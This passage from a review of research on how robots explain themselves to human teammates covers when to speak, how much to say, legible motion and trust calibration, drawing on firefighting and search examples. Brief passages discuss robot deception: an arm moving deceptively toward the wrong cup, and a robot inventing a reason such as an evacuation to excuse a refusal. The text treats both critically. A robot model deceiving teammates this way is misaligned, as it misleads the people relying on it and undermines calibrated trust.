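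In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), experts who made decisions with a software agent found its explanations useful, but mostly in retrospect. They seldom asked for one during the tasks, mainly because they were short of time. When they did ask, it was usually because the agent had disagreed with their first decision. In one arrangement, the agent decided so fast that all the experts felt overwhelmed, and they felt they learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations.

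Saying too little also causes problems. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024) warns that too much information weakens a person's grasp of the situation, while too little leads people to misuse the robot or stop using it. The benefit of an explanation can also take time to appear. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time if the robot had explained. Measuring trust only at the moment of refusal would have missed this benefit.

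One simple policy is to explain only on request. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) chose this for a chat interface to underwater vehicles in *Explain Yourself*, reasoning that people don't narrate everything they do but can explain it if asked. This suits an operator with a screen in front of her, but the firefighter can't ask about a danger he doesn't know exists.

Another policy is to explain whatever is likely to surprise people. In the kitchen survey by Wang and colleagues, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%. Their software keeps a list, for each robot action, of the actions a person would expect next. If the next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so it never explains the same sequence twice.

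This limits habituation, but the list stores actions without the reasons for them. If a search robot had once explained that it was turning east because the floor was weak, it would say nothing when it later made the same turn because of gas.

### A rule for when to speak

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023) weigh the benefits of speaking against its drawbacks for robots that recommend routes to a person. They define a justification as an explanation given when the robot's expectations differ from the person's, with the aim of convincing or influencing the person. A message can fit this definition without meeting the earlier conditions for a successful justification, since poor reasons can influence people.

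The rule compares the route the robot now recommends with the route it thinks the person has in mind:

- D is the gap between the reward the robot expects from its route and the reward the person expects from theirs, ignoring the sign.
- T is the gap between the two routes themselves. Each square of the map that lies on only one of them adds gᵈ, where d is its distance from the person and g is a number below 1.
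- V, the value of speaking, is the largest of αD, βT and γD + κT.
- The robot speaks if V is greater than C, the cost of interrupting.

The designers choose the four weights (α, β, γ and κ), and they set C to suit the task and the way the robot communicates. The powers of g make nearby differences count for more, because people care more about the steps just ahead of them. If g is 0.8, a square one step away adds 0.8 to T, and a square ten steps away adds 0.11.

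Suppose D = 3, T = 4, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, γ = 0.2, κ = 0.1 and C = 1. Then αD is 1.5, βT is 1, and γD + κT is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The largest value, 1.5, exceeds C, so the robot speaks. If D were 1 and T were 3, the three values would be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, all below C, and the robot would stay silent.

The combined term γD + κT is meant for cases where both gaps are moderate. With the weights above, it can never be the largest of the three terms, so it has no effect. If the designers doubled γ and κ to 0.4 and 0.2, then for gaps of D = 1.6 and T = 3 the three terms would be 0.8, 0.75 and 1.24. The robot would then speak, although neither gap is large enough on its own to make it do so.

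T matters because D can miss a dangerous change. Suppose the robot last told the firefighter that north was worth 12 points. A new scan cuts north to −5, and the robot now recommends east, which is also worth 12. The firefighter and the robot both expect 12 points, so D is 0, and a robot using only D would let him walk north without warning him. T detects the change because the two routes separate at the next junction. But neither D nor T includes the 17 points he would lose by ignoring the new advice. The rule measures only how surprising the advice will be, so a rescue service would probably want to add a term for the stakes.

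The robot can't observe what the person expects, so Luebbers and colleagues have it assume that he still believes its last message and plans the best route from that. This is reasonable if the robot is his only source of information, but it fails if he has heard something else over the radio or never accepted the last message. In their main experiment, people who received no justifications departed from the recommended move about 30% of the time, so the drones' last message often didn't predict what a player would do. Also, if every updated route resets the robot's estimate of what the person believes, a route that shifts slightly each turn could end up reversed without any single shift being large enough to mention.

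### Testing the timing

Luebbers and colleagues first tested only the timing of justifications, on ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction whom they treated as experts. The students watched videos of a treasure hunt in a maze, where drones with noisy detectors advise a player where to dig. Each game lasted 21 turns. The video paused whenever the drones could offer a justification, and the students rated from 1 to 5 how useful one would be at that point.

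| When the drones justified their advice | Justifications per game | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| At fixed intervals | 5 | 2.74 |
| When the rule triggered | 5 | 4.16 |

The comparison with fixed intervals is more informative than the comparison with speaking every turn, because both versions spoke five times and differed only in timing. Speaking every turn was almost certain to get a low score. If five of those 21 justifications had been as useful as the rule's five, the other sixteen would have averaged about 1.8 and lowered the mean, even if they did no harm. To show that constant explanation dulls people's responses, the study would have needed players who sat through it and then had to react to something important. These students were watching videos, and nothing depended on whether they paid attention.

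Other evidence is mixed. *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) studied the trade-offs between explanation strategies in a virtual search-and-rescue task. Wang and colleagues describe these strategies as explaining always, on request or never, and cite the study as evidence that well-timed explanations improve team performance. But *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022) found no large effects from adapting the content of a rescue robot's messages, though it suggests that tailoring them to a model of the individual that includes workload and trust might still help.

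### Outcomes or evidence

The main experiment by Luebbers and colleagues used the rule to decide when the drones spoke and varied what they said. The 91 participants left after exclusions were recruited online. They played two rounds of 60 turns on a grid of 18 by 27 squares with 25 buried treasures, and earned $3 plus 5 cents for each treasure they dug up. A line on the map showed the drones' recommended route. When the rule triggered, the old route also appeared in grey, with one of four kinds of justification. A control group got recommendations but no justifications.

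| | About the whole task | About the next target |
|---|---|---|
| By outcome | How many targets the new path should yield overall, compared with the old one | How many moves the new path should take to reach a target, compared with the old one |
| By evidence | A map coloured by the chance of treasure in every square, with figures for the old and new goals | The chances at the old and new goals only |

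The paper calls the outcome kind "policy-based" and the evidence kind "environment-based". These are the averages for each pair and for the control group, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | By outcome | By evidence | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance over the whole game | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Compliance on turns when the rule triggered | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Targets found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
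| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Seconds per move when the rule triggered | 1.70 | 2.93 | 1.85 |
| Trust in the system | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| How interpretable the justifications were | 4.28 | 5.20 | – |

Participants had higher overall compliance and found more targets when the drones justified themselves by outcome than when they gave evidence or no justification. They also moved faster than participants who got no justification. Evidence did not significantly improve compliance or targets found over no justification. Yet in 80 usable surveys, participants rated the drones that gave evidence as more trustworthy than those that gave outcomes, and their justifications as easier to interpret.

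The outcome group led the control group by nearly 13 points over the whole game, but by only 7 on the turns when the drones justified a change of route, a difference that was not statistically significant. The outcome sentences seem to have worked more by making people readier to follow the drones in general than by persuading them when they disagreed.

Stating the expected outcome persuades players because they only have to compare two numbers, such as 9 targets on the new path and 7 on the old one. The explanation doesn't mention what the drones detected or where, so players have nothing in it to dispute. If players instead see that the chance of treasure at the old goal has dropped from 40% to 10%, they learn what changed the drones' recommendation and can ask whether a noisy detector deserves that much weight. Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge that outcome explanations leave little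 room for critical thought.

The outcome figures may not be fully faithful. The drones couldn't calculate the total number of targets exactly, so the software estimated it with a rule of thumb that combined the odds on the recommended route with the overall uncertainty of the map. The message with the highest compliance, 84.7%, therefore contained a number produced for the message rather than taken directly from the planner.

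The experiment varied the format of the explanation as well as the type of reason. It presented outcomes in a sentence and evidence on a map, so the format may account for some of the difference. The figures on the evidence maps switched between old and new values every 1.5 seconds, and participants may have spent part of the extra thinking time waiting for them to change. Giving the evidence in a spoken sentence, such as "The chance at your old goal fell from 40% to 10%", would have made the comparison fairer.

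The drones were good at the task, so the more often participants complied, the more they found (a correlation of 0.77). Luebbers and colleagues recommend giving outcomes when the robot is more competent than the person or when the person must decide in a hurry, and evidence when the person has expertise the robot lacks. They also sketched an augmented-reality display that would choose between the two based on the drone's confidence. This is risky if the confidence is misplaced, because it determines whether anyone sees the drone's evidence. The search robot could instead give the firefighter the outcome and at the same time send the floor scan to the operator, who has a screen and a few seconds to look.

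### Speaking before something fails

Besides announcing a change of plan, a robot can speak when an action fails or is about to fail. In *Reactive or Proactive?* by LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), 186 people watched videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and place it in a tray. An experimenter interfered by emptying or moving the screw bin, or by putting the tray out of reach. One version of the robot monitored the conditions each action depended on, such as the tray being within reach, and spoke as soon as one was no longer met. The other two versions spoke only after an action had failed.

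| What the robot reported | Bin empty: right cause | Bin moved: right cause | Tray too far: right cause | Spoke at an appropriate time (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afterwards, only that it could not complete the task | 24% | 59% | 33% | 3.76 |
| Afterwards, which action had failed | 38% | 57% | 39% | 4.35 |
| Beforehand, which condition was not met | 63% | 73% | 81% | 5.52 |

The three middle columns give the share of participants who then identified the true cause. Early warnings did best throughout, and 127 of the 186 participants preferred them. But only the early message named the cause, so we can't separate the effect of speaking sooner from that of saying more. The two late messages came at the same point, yet people rated the timing of the more informative one higher, which suggests that content matters a lot. A robot that named the cause after failing might have closed much of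 the gap.

A robot that speaks early also speaks before it has tried to solve the problem itself. One participant thought a delay made sense if the robot was using it to troubleshoot. Every video contained a real obstacle, so participants never saw warnings about failures that didn't happen, which would make a firefighter stop listening.

### How many reasons, and how much detail

Once the robot has decided to speak, it must choose how many reasons to give and how much detail to give for each. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) calls the number of reasons completeness. It calls the level of detail soundness, because an explanation based on a simplified account of the vehicle describes less accurately how it works. A less sound explanation in this sense is less detailed, but not necessarily false.

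They tested the combinations on their chat interface for underwater vehicles. An operator sees the vehicle spiralling upwards and asks why. At first, the software has medium confidence in each of two possible reasons. The vehicle may be surfacing for a GPS fix or moving to its safe travelling depth. A complete answer gives both reasons, and an incomplete one gives only the most likely. A detailed answer adds that the fix comes at the start of a survey and improves the quality of the data. When the operator asks again later, the software has more information and confirms the GPS fix with high confidence.

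Twenty-one people who worked with such vehicles watched three recorded missions, seven people to each version, and rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations helped them.

| Version | Helped me understand how the vehicles work | Helped me understand what they were doing | Worth reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 5.76 |
| One reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 5.62 |
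| All reasons, briefly | 5.57 | 6.14 | 6.24 |

Giving all the reasons briefly scored significantly higher than the other two versions on both questions about understanding. The differences in "worth reading" and trust ratings were not significant. The single-reason version did particularly poorly in a mission where the most likely reason changed between the operator's two questions. For people who had seen only one reason, the software's explanation seemed to change, while the others had known both possible reasons from the start. By the third mission, though, the single-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work, so its disadvantage may fade with more time to learn.

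Chiyah Garcia and colleagues modelled their study on an earlier one about song recommendations, which found that people understood best with many reasons and full detail. They suggest that the detail was redundant for their own participants because they already knew the vehicles well. That is plausible, and it would mean a new operator needs the longer version. But seven people per group is too few to support either conclusion firmly, and the participants rated their own understanding and were not asked to predict what a vehicle would do.

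Whatever their length, the explanations may also be unfaithful, because the software inferred the vehicle's reasons instead of reading them from its planner. The researchers had an expert talk through videos of missions and built a decision tree from the expert's reasons, which the software then matched to the current mission. This lets the method work with any vehicle, even one driven by a neural network, but it carries the same risk of unfaithfulness as other after-the-fact explanations. The confidence labels at least show the operator that she is reading an inference. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had reported informal feedback that hedges such as "it is likely" might lower users' confidence in the system, and concluded that hedges may not suit high-risk work. But lower confidence seems appropriate if the software is guessing.

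Explanations can also be too short. Wang and colleagues had people rate six kinds of explanation for a kitchen robot's odd behaviour, such as going to the dishwasher before it had collected any cups. Explanations that named the key circumstance, such as the dishwasher door being closed, averaged 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness. Adding an unnecessary further step lowered the average to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations that named only the robot's overall goal or only its action scored 1.59 and 1.53. Omitting the key circumstance therefore lowered ratings far more than adding unnecessary information. However, participants answered a questionnaire at their own pace, and a firefighter might well be less patient with the long list.

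### When to ask for help

A robot also interrupts people when it needs something from them. Many robots call the operator after standing still for a fixed number of seconds. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to ask only when an answer was likely to help. Their software learned from 134 simulated missions to predict how well the robot would progress alone and how much an operator's intervention would help. In training, the robot gained points for requests that led to progress and lost points for unnecessary or useless ones. It learned to ask mostly when it was unlikely to progress well alone, and in those cases it asked more often when it expected help to work.

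Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor site. Each completed three ten-minute sessions: one with no alerts, one with alerts from a threshold rule and one with the learned alerts. The threshold rule alerted them if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected throughout each session, so every alert interrupted that work.

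| | No alerts | Threshold | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts interrupted people 37% less often than the threshold rule, and the robot covered more ground. Workload was highest with no alerts, when people had to keep checking the robot themselves, so a well-timed interruption can save more attention than it takes. Because a stuck robot sometimes frees itself, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the help caused the progress after an alert. They replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without intervention, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with it.

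Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. It was slightly higher with the threshold rule than with the learned alerts. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because people expect a robot to call after it has visibly stopped. Participants rated the two kinds of alert almost equally useful, at 5.21 and 5.29, although one led to progress far more often. These ratings did not reflect a difference that was clear from the explored area and the number of alerts, and ratings were the only data that the ten students in the treasure-hunt timing test provided.

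## Explaining to a team, and how explanations change it

Explaining a decision to a team is harder than explaining it to one operator, because team members depend on one another's actions, know different things and talk among themselves. Suppose the search robot tells its operator that it turned east because a scan gave a 10% chance of collapse to the north. She radios the firefighter that the north floor is bad, and he tells the crew behind him that the north side has collapsed. After two retellings, the robot's accurate explanation has become a false report.

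Team discussion can also correct an explanation. Someone in the crew may know that engineers propped up the north floor an hour ago, information that neither the robot nor the operator had.

### Who needs what from whom

The research institute IHMC (2017) defines interdependence as the relationships that people or machines use to manage their dependencies when they work together. A dependency is required when one party can't do its part without the other, and opportunistic when each could manage alone but they do better together.

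Matthew Johnson worked with Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, among others, on Coactive Design, a method for building robots that act as interdependent teammates instead of remote-controlled tools or machines that work alone. The method has three requirements. Observability means teammates can see the relevant parts of each other's situation and progress. Predictability means they can anticipate each other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means they can influence what the other does next.

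Suppose the search robot and the firefighter have to search a room behind a closed fire door. The robot can scan floors but can't open doors. The table lists what the firefighter needs from the robot at each step.

| Step | Dependency | What he must be able to see | What he must be able to predict | What he must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot scans the floor by the door | Opportunistic: he could test it himself, more slowly | The result and the scan's age | That it will finish before he steps forward | Ask for another scan |
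| He opens the door | Required: the robot can't | That the robot is waiting for him | That it will stay back until he is clear | Tell it to back up or go in |
| Robot searches the room | Opportunistic: he could go in, at more risk | Where it is and what it has found | When it will come out | Call it back |

The table shows where an explanation is necessary. If the robot stops silently at the door, the firefighter may think it has broken down and walk off. If it says "I'm waiting for you to open the door", he knows why it stopped and how to get it moving again. During the room search, a display of the robot's position may be enough. Directability also affects how useful an explanation is. Learning that the scan is ten minutes old helps the firefighter much more if he can order a new one.

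Filling in such a table takes judgment but no equations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams* (2019), Lawless, Mittu and colleagues argued that researchers must go further and master interdependence mathematically if machines are to explain their actions to teammates and to society.

Suppose the firefighter and a hose crew both plan to go north. Going north together is worth 4 points to the rescue, going east together is worth 10, and splitting up is worth 0 because the firefighter would have no water. If the robot explains the weak floor to neither of them, the team gets 4 points. If it tells only one, that one goes east alone and the team gets 0. If it tells both, the team gets 10. Software that valued each listener separately would calculate that telling either one lowers the team's score by 4 points, so it would tell neither.

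Game theory handles this case easily once somebody has written down the points. There are also mathematical models of what one listener believes, as in model reconciliation, and of what an onlooker infers from a robot's movement. It is harder to find out what each member of a real team currently believes and how each person's choice affects the others, and better equations alone won't provide that information. Read strictly, the claim by Lawless and colleagues is too strong, since crew leaders explain things to their crews every day without a theory, and a designer can plan many of a robot's messages by hand. The claim is more convincing for a robot that must decide by itself whom to tell in a changing situation.

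Verhagen's 2026 thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, tested whether the effect of explanations changes with interdependence, or how much a person and an agent rely on each other. Verhagen calls an agent transparent if it discloses information and explainable if it clarifies that information. A robot that says "I'm going east" is transparent, and one that adds "because the north floor is weak" is also explainable. In simulated tasks, the effects of both transparency and explainability on teamwork depended on interdependence. In the 2022 rescue simulation that tried adapting a robot's messages, which Verhagen also led with 72 participants, only explanations improved people's awareness of the situation compared with silence when interdependence was high.

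The thesis also reports first evidence that acting jointly with an agent helps people trust it more accurately. This is plausible, because someone who lifts a beam with a robot immediately learns whether it can carry its share. In morally sensitive situations, people preferred to be more involved rather than give the agent more autonomy, and they took on more moral responsibility when it explained the possible consequences. Verhagen sees this as a way to raise moral awareness. It could also be unfair to an operator who has only four seconds to read about the consequences and is then blamed for them.

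Verhagen built TEAMS for firefighters, a system in which the robot proposes where to drive next, explains the proposal and then drives there itself. It is meant for smoke so thick that an operator can't steer by camera. Verhagen compared it with remote control in tests with people who used the systems in person and with experts and non-experts who watched videos. Verhagen lists the thesis's reliance on pairs of one person and one agent as a limitation, so the results may not hold for a crew of five.

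### What movement tells an onlooker

A teammate can learn some things from a robot's movement, without words. If the search robot drifted towards the east side of the hallway several metres before the junction, a firefighter behind it would know where it was going before it turned. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable movement, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, from legible movement, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

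Predictable and legible movement can conflict when an arm reaches for one of two cups. Suppose the cups stand 10 centimetres apart, 40 centimetres in front of the hand, and the arm has to pick up the right-hand one. The predictable movement is a straight line, but a person across the table can hardly tell at first which cup the arm will take. A legible movement first bends out to the right, away from the other cup, and then comes in to the right-hand one.

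Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, modelled the observer's guess. They assumed that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. The full calculation adds up every path the hand could still take to each goal. Counting only the cheapest one gives a simpler version:

- P(G | path so far) is proportional to P(G) × exp(−waste(G))
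- waste(G) = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to G − cheapest cost from the start to G

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was beforehand. In other words, the observer favours the goal for which the movement so far has wasted the least effort. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual score for a whole movement:

- Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

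Here G* is the true goal, and the weight f(t) is larger near the start, so early hints count for more.

In the cup example, let cost be length in centimetres, and suppose the observer initially thinks the cups are equally likely. The hand starts midway between them. On the curved reach, it is 5 centimetres to the right after moving forward 10 centimetres, and 6 centimetres to the right at both 20 and 30. The table gives the probability that the observer assigns to the right-hand cup.

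| Distance forward | Straight reach | Curved reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 84% |
| 20 cm | 77% | 94% |
| 30 cm | 96% | 99% |

If the three rows have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight reach has a legibility of 0.72 and the curved one 0.90. The curve is only about 1 centimetre longer. But Dragan and Srinivasa also score predictability, as exp(−cost), and the curved reach scores just 38% as high as the straight one.

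The formula covers only two cups, so it keeps rating a wider bend as clearer, even when the hand swings out over the edge of the table. By then, a person would start to wonder whether the arm was reaching for something else or had broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the movement could depart from what people expect. In their studies with novices, legibility rose significantly within the limit, but movement beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

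Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, went on to test predictable and legible movement in a physical task that a person and a robot did together. The results suggest that such movement improves performance and makes people more comfortable with the robot and more likely to trust it. The thesis also adapts the mathematics to deception. An arm can bend towards the left-hand cup first and take the right-hand one at the last moment, so a clear movement doesn't prove that the robot has the goal it seems to have. Even when the robot isn't deceiving anyone, its movement conveys only the goal, so the firefighter can see that the robot is going east but not that the north floor is weak.

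Movement can also show a person what the robot has inferred about them. When someone steers a robot arm with a joystick and software assists, the software has to infer the person's goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the software moves the arm in a way that reveals this inference, and how much control it takes signals how confident it is. If the arm is heading for the wrong cup, the person can then correct it before it gets there.

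### One message for everyone or one for each

People watching a robot see the same movement from different places. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who could see everything. Their own method plans for an observer with a particular viewpoint. In the cup example, someone looking down from above sees the full 5-centimetre bend. Someone whose line of sight is at 30 degrees to the direction of the bend sees 2.5 centimetres, and someone looking straight along that direction sees none.

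With two onlookers, a planner can maximise the lower of the probabilities they assign to the true goal. This usually makes the path longer, but it avoids a problem with maximising the average, which might make the goal obvious to one onlooker and leave the other unsure. That is dangerous if the unsure onlooker is standing in the robot's way.

When a robot explains itself in words, it can address people separately. In the earlier example with three corridors, it took B because rubble blocked A and water filled C. Suppose the operator thinks A is open and C is locked, while the firefighter has seen the rubble but thinks C is open and dry. The robot can explain its route by telling the operator "A is blocked" and the firefighter "C is flooded", or by telling both "A is blocked, and C is flooded". Software can find this joint explanation with the method for conformant explanations, by treating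 the two listeners as two possible versions of one listener.

Whether separate messages or one joint message is better depends partly on the channel. If each fact takes 3 seconds to state and two people with private channels each need a different one, separate messages take 3 seconds of each person's attention and a joint message takes 6. On a shared radio, separate messages save no time because both people hear both. If six people each lack one of the same three facts, separate messages would occupy the radio for 18 seconds and a joint message for 9.

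Private explanations can also fail when teammates talk to each other. The operator has heard about rubble and the firefighter about water, so when they compare notes they may conclude that the robot contradicts itself. Her explanation also no longer holds once he mentions that C is unlocked. A sensible default is therefore a joint explanation that still holds after people pool what they know, with details for individuals on request. The robot should depart from this default when a detail is confidential, such as the condition of an injured person whose relatives are within earshot.

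### When a robot turns a teammate down

Interdependence is most obvious when one member asks for help and another refuses. Webb and colleagues studied this with a firefighting game in which players could put out some fires alone but needed a robot's help with others. Halfway through, the robot declined to come because it was helping someone leave the building, which the player couldn't see. It told 19 players only "I'm busy." It also gave the other 19 the reason: "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." In both versions it came back after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game.

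| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The difference at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Results were less clear on the longer trust questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. Average scores fell by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues note that only the drop without the reason was significant, but the two drops are so close that they hardly show a benefit. On two single questions, about whether the robot had integrity and whether it acted as part of the team, ratings rose with the reason and fell without it.

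The robot's longer message justified its decision as well as explaining it, since most people accept that evacuating someone comes before putting out a fire. It was also more polite. A third version with an equally polite but weaker reason, such as recharging, would show whether players cared about the quality of the reason or just disliked the curt reply. Players could not check the reason, so an invented evacuation would presumably have worked just as well. Inventing one is somewhat tempting, because Webb and colleagues cite a navigation study by Bai and Chen in which a robot that had departed from a person's instructions regained the most trust by blaming outside circumstances, and the least by attributing the failure to its own integrity.

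A real crew would complicate the result. A second firefighter could have radioed in to support the robot's explanation if he had seen the evacuation, or to discredit it if he had seen the robot standing idle.

### Robots in group conversations

In conversation, a robot with several listeners must also decide whom to speak to, and the people it leaves out may wonder why. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to make this choice from a record of who had spoken to whom, for how long and in what way. One version picks the listener and the kind of remark in a single step, such as "ask the whole group a question". Another decides in stages, for instance whether to address one person or everyone, whether to start a topic or respond, and then what kind of remark to make.

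To explain the network's choices, the researchers trained simple decision trees to imitate it and had a language model put the trees' conditions into words. The staged network has a tree for each stage, so its explanation can give a reason for each stage. Like other after-the-fact explanations, these may not reflect how the network actually made its choice.

Twenty people recruited online watched clips of the robot talking to two people and compared the two kinds of explanation, making 80 judgments. They chose the staged explanation 45 times and the single-step one 23 times, and accepted both or neither in the other 12. The ratings don't establish that people found the staged explanations more helpful, although the paper's abstract says they did. Satisfaction averaged 3.59 for staged explanations and 3.34 for single-step ones, and scores on the researchers' own questions were 4.28 and 4.18,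 with neither difference significant. People predicted whom the robot would address and what it would do no better with either kind of explanation than with none. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several choices were often reasonable.

These raters were onlookers, whereas a group member hears the explanation in front of the others. The network's inputs include how long each person has spoken, so a faithful explanation might be "I asked Anna because she had said the least." That could embarrass Anna, or prompt her talkative friend to let her speak. In a separate test, six pairs of people talked with the robot for about three minutes at a time. They rated the staged version 2.83 out of 5 for balancing participation and the other version 2.42, both below the midpoint of the scale.

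A robot's remarks can also change how people treat each other. In *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (Sebo, Traeger and colleagues, 2018), 35 teams of three people worked with a robot that made either neutral remarks or vulnerable ones, such as admitting a mistake. In tense moments, people whose robot made vulnerable remarks were more likely to explain their own failures to the group, console a teammate who had made a mistake and laugh together.

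Traeger, Sebo and colleagues (2020) followed this up in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*. In their study, 51 groups of three people each played 30 rounds of a game with a robot. People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked substantially more to each other, and shared the conversation somewhat more evenly, than people whose robot made neutral remarks or none.

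So if the search robot tells the whole crew that it misread a scan, a firefighter may find it easier to admit that he skipped a room. That alone can make it worth having a robot explain its error, even to people who don't need the information. More conversation is an advantage in a game, but it may not be on a busy radio channel. The researchers chose the robot's remarks, so the effect doesn't depend on a robot working out what it did wrong.

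### Telling people what to correct

Admitting a gap in its knowledge is more useful for a robot if a teammate can fill it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied a robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee from people who guide it through the movement. Suppose someone guides it three times, and the cup tilts by 2, 3 and 2 degrees and passes a laptop at distances of 12, 35 and 60 centimetres. The small, steady tilt suggests the person cares about keeping the cup upright. The varying distance could mean that the laptop doesn't matter, or that the person was too busy with the cup to think about it.

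The software looks for such variation. Since it can't compare degrees with centimetres directly, it simulates many demonstrations, some by people who attend to a feature and some by people who ignore it, to learn how much variation is normal in each case. After a language model removes features irrelevant to the task, the software finds the set of neglected features that best fits the real demonstrations. The robot then names what it is unsure of, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. The researchers call this sentence an explanation, although it describes what the robot doesn't know, not why it acted.

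Twelve people tried three versions of the request on a real robot arm. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of what the robot learned, on a scale where a change of 1 would span the whole range from the worst test movement to the best.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in quality | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
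| Showed how it would move now | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature helped on average. Its advantage over the other two versions was small but significant, while workload and preference did not differ significantly. Some people liked seeing the robot's own attempt because it gave them a concrete movement to fix, but after watching it they often misjudged which feature the robot had got wrong.

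The gain depends on how the software uses the demonstrations. The software gave extra weight to a feature the robot had named, on the assumption that people were concentrating on it. Without that weighting, the new demonstrations made the robot slightly worse (−0.017). When all three versions used the same weighting, they no longer differed significantly. So naming a feature helps partly because it gives the robot information about what its teacher is paying attention to.

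Naming one feature also made people less careful about the others, and their demonstrations varied more on them. This is harmless if the robot names the right feature, which it always did in this study because the researchers chose it. But if a robot named the laptop when it needed to learn about the person sitting nearby, it could get careless demonstrations of how to act around that person.

In a team, a correction also affects people who weren't there when it happened. If the day shift teaches the arm to keep half a metre away from laptops, the night shift will see it take a strange detour around an unattended laptop. The robot then has to explain a rule that came from a colleague, and it can do so faithfully only if it has recorded who taught it what.

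## Whether explanations lead people to trust rightly

A firefighter who has heard the robot's explanation still has to decide whether to do as it recommends. His trust is calibrated if it is high where the robot is reliable and low where it isn't, so a good explanation should sometimes make him trust the robot less. Each recommendation can turn out in four ways:

| | The person follows the robot | The person overrides it |
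|---|---|---|
| The robot is right | Correct acceptance | Disuse |
| The robot is wrong | Misuse | Correct override |

"Misuse" and "disuse" are the usual terms in research on automation, including recent work such as *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Compliance includes both correct acceptance and misuse, so it can rise even if people's decisions don't improve.

### When more compliance makes things worse

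In the treasure-hunt experiment, players complied 73% of the time when the drones gave evidence and 83% when they gave expected outcomes. To see whether such a rise is good, suppose that a person working alone is right 70% of the time. She follows the robot in a fixed share of decisions, whether or not it is right, and uses her own judgment in the rest. If c is her compliance and r is how often the robot is right, then:

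- Success = c × r + (1 − c) × 0.7

| How often the robot is right | Success at 73% compliance | Success at 83% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.6% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 55.4% | 53.4% |

The extra compliance helps her with the better robot, hurts her with the worse one, and would make no difference with a robot that is right 70% of the time.

She could gain much more by following the robot's recommendations selectively. Suppose the robot is right half the time, and she follows 96% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. Her compliance is still 73%, but her success rises from 55.4% to 66.9%. An experiment that measured only compliance would not detect the improvement.

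### A scout with a faulty camera

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) tested whether explanations help people judge when to follow a robot's advice. In their online simulation, a person and a robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building and calls it safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. Using the gear takes about a minute. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team then has to search the whole town again.

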